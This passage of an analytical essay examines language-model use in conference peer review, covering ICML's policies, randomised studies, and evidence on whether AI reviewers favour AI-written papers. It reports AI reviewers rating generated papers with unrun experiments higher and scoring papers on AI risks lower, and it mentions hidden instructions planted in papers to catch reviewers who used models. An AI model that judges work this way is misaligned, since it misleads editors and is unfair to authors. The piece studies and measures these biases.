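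Reviewers also use models on their own initiative. For 2026, ICML offered one policy that banned language models in reviewing and another that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Under the permissive policy, ICML restricted the choice of model only to protect privacy. Ana could therefore have used her employer's model to help her read a paper about a competitor.

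The ban was hard to enforce. ICML's hidden instructions caught 506 reviewers using a model after they had agreed not to, 51 of them in more than half of their reviews. The method flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, but Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that it was easy to get around and probably caught only the most careless users. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of responding reviewers who had been under the ban admitted using a model.

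That survey is part of *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a larger study by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) that also included a randomised experiment. The researchers took the papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth (1,686) to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. The researchers also randomly assigned some reviewers to one policy or the other and compared their scores on 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The difference was 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

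So the choice of policy made almost no difference to scores. The effect of using a model is less certain, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram classified 48% of the randomised reviewers' reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed how only 13 in 100 reviews were produced, a model could have raised the score in each of those by about half a point and the average would still fall within the interval. The survey suggests a much larger difference in use, 22.5% under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy, which would lower that limit to about 0.1 points. Both estimates are averages over all papers, so they can't show whether reviewers who use AI are kinder to papers written with AI.

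### Do models prefer text written by models?

Ben has no stake in the paper, but his model could still favour it. In *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), two OpenAI models wrote new abstracts for 100 scientific papers after reading the rest of each paper. Several models then saw the original and new abstracts side by side, without being told who wrote them, and chose which paper to include in a literature review. Research assistants made a similar choice, and the table counts only cases where they had a preference.

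| Who chose | Chose GPT-3.5's abstract over the human one | Chose GPT-4's abstract over the human one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 77% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 67% | 82% |
| Llama-3-70B | 54% | 82% |
| Research assistants | 53% | 65% |

The models chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than people did, but people also tended to choose them. GPT-4 may have written better abstracts, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of their study inconclusive. Their evidence of bias is stronger for product descriptions, where GPT-4 usually chose its own text but people usually chose the human-written one.

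The table shows little evidence that a model favours its own abstracts in particular. GPT-3.5 chose its own abstracts about half the time, no more often than the research assistants chose them, and it chose GPT-4's much more often. Models from Mistral and Meta chose GPT-4's abstracts at least as often as GPT-4 did.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whole papers and, in a revised version, newer AI reviewers. For each of 100 papers submitted to ICLR, the researchers had two DeepSeek models produce a matching paper from the same keywords. Three AI reviewers then scored all 200 papers on a scale of 1 to 10.

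| AI reviewer | Average for human papers | Average for DeepSeek's papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 0.17 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 0.14 |

All three reviewers preferred the generated papers, which is worrying because nobody had run the experiments in them. To save money, the researchers had the models predict the results, and they capped each claimed improvement at the one in the matching human paper. The reviewers were therefore rewarding plausible numbers and fluent text. GPT-5.5 favored DeepSeek's papers the most, by almost twice as much as the DeepSeek reviewer did.

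Li and colleagues also asked people to compare 15 of the pairs. In 30 judgements, people preferred the human paper 17 times (57%) and the generated one 10 times (33%), with three ties. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The researchers had picked the pairs in which the AI reviewers most favoured the generated paper, so they were likely to find cases the models had misjudged. With so few judgements, the difference could also easily be chance.

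Another test in the same study is more convincing because a model rewrote part of each human paper while keeping its content. With 40% of the text rewritten, the AI reviewers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites three other recent studies in which paraphrasing or style changed the scores that models gave. This suggests that the AI-written prose might slightly raise the score Ben's model gives the paper, though it might well have the same effect on another company's model.

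The AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* also had a bias that would suit the companies that make them. They scored papers that expose the failures or risks of AI models 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even when human reviewers had scored the two equally. The researchers suspect that training makes models prefer a positive tone, which would explain the gap without any bias toward a company. But either cause could lead a vendor's model to give an unfairly low score to a paper critical of that vendor.

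### How the favouritism shrank

Real conferences also seem to show favouritism at first. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from a language model, and called a text AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

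| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both groups, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for subject area.

But these averages compare different papers, and the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews may have been better than those that didn't. The researchers therefore compared the two ratings of the same paper, using only the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. Ratings from AI-assisted reviews were now 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for human ones. The extra boost for AI-assisted papers had fallen from 0.38 points to about 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant.

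To explain the remaining difference, they set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper, used its rating as a rough measure of the paper's quality, and compared the other reviews. For the weakest papers, ratings were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human ones. For good papers there was no gap. The weakest group included 52% of AI-assisted papers, compared with 28% of human papers.

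Together, these facts can look like favouritism when there isn't any. Suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every weak paper, whether AI-assisted or human-written, and nothing to the others. AI-assisted papers then gain 0.23 points on average, because 52% of them are weak, and human papers gain 0.12. The difference of about 0.11 points is almost exactly what remained after the researchers compared reviews of the same paper.

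They also repeated the first analysis using only accepted papers, which are mostly good, and found no significant favouritism. This check is less persuasive than the others because the reviews helped decide which papers ICLR accepted.

In a final experiment, GPT-4o reviewed several hundred papers without human involvement and rated nearly all of them 6 or 7. A reviewer that scores so uniformly will appear most lenient toward the weakest papers, and therefore toward AI-assisted ones, even without recognising how they were written.

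The evidence against large, general favouritism is good, but some may remain. One of the analyses found that AI-assisted papers of middling quality received about half a point extra, which can decide acceptance for such papers. The comparison of reviews of the same paper didn't confirm this, but each of the middle groups had fewer than 70 AI-assisted papers. A single review is also a crude measure of quality, as the WSDM experiment on authors' names showed.

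These results don't necessarily contradict *LLM-REVal*. In the conference data, a person submitted each AI-assisted review and could correct the model's judgement or use it only to tidy their prose. The AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* worked alone on papers written entirely by models. Organisers should probably worry more about a model that scores papers by itself than about Ben, provided he forms his own opinion.

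### Separating self-preference from quality

The conference data can't show whether Ben's model favours its own writing in particular, because word frequencies don't identify which model an author or reviewer used. Earlier studies found that models prefer their own output, but many had trouble separating this preference from differences in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that when a strong model judges its own answers against a much weaker model's, it may be right to choose its own every time.

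Using reviewers from several companies helps to address models' possible bias towards their own company's text. Suppose models from companies A and B each draft a paper from the same research notes. A's reviewer gives A's draft a 6.0 and B's a 5.6. B's reviewer gives them 5.9 and 5.7. Both score A's draft higher, by 0.4 and 0.2 points respectively. This agreement suggests that A's draft really is better, and only the 0.2-point difference between the two gaps could reflect bias. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a similar comparison to check its own judges, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that decide whether an AI review has found a planted error.

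*LLM-REVal* uses only half of this design, since DeepSeek's models wrote all the generated papers. But the DeepSeek reviewer didn't favor those papers noticeably more than the other reviewers did, which is evidence against strong self-preference.

### Should a shared model count as a conflict?

The published conflict-of-interest rules of NeurIPS and ICML don't treat an author and a reviewer using the same model as a conflict, and neither does ICML's or ICLR's policy on AI in reviewing. NeurIPS and ICML also don't count using a company's product as a tie to its employees. ICML's rule on financial conflicts comes closest, but it concerns support from a company, so it would not cover a team that paid for its model.

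On present evidence, conference organisers are right not to ban reviewers who use the same model as a paper's authors. A ban would also exclude many reviewers. Suppose half of researchers use one model, 30% a second and 20% a third, and each uses only one. A randomly chosen reviewer would then use the same model as a single author 38% of the time. If a team's members used all three models, the ban would exclude every reviewer. Organisers would also need to know which models everyone used, and ICLR's suggested wording for authors does not include a model's name.

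ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model on a review to submit the assessment they wrote without it, along with their exchanges with the model. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs can use it to check the review. If a reviewer disliked the paper before consulting the model and praised it afterwards, the chairs could ask why. This addresses the actual danger, that a model changes a reviewer's verdict, without requiring anyone to check whether the paper and the review were written with the same model.

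A shared model could also do harm by making the same mistake twice. In the training-algorithm paper described earlier, a model suggested the inequality that completes Lemma 3. If the inequality were subtly false and a reviewer asked the same model to check it, the model might well miss its own error. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 41% of ICML reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model to check technical correctness, which the policy neither clearly allowed nor banned.

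Conflict rules are a poor remedy for this, because Ben is neither biased nor dishonest and may be the best person to judge the paper. He should check the inequality himself or use a different company's model. Similarly, a conference that runs its own AI reviewer could have models from two companies check each paper. At AAAI's price of less than a dollar per paper, the second check would cost little, and if each company paid for its own model, neither would be the only sponsor of the reviews.
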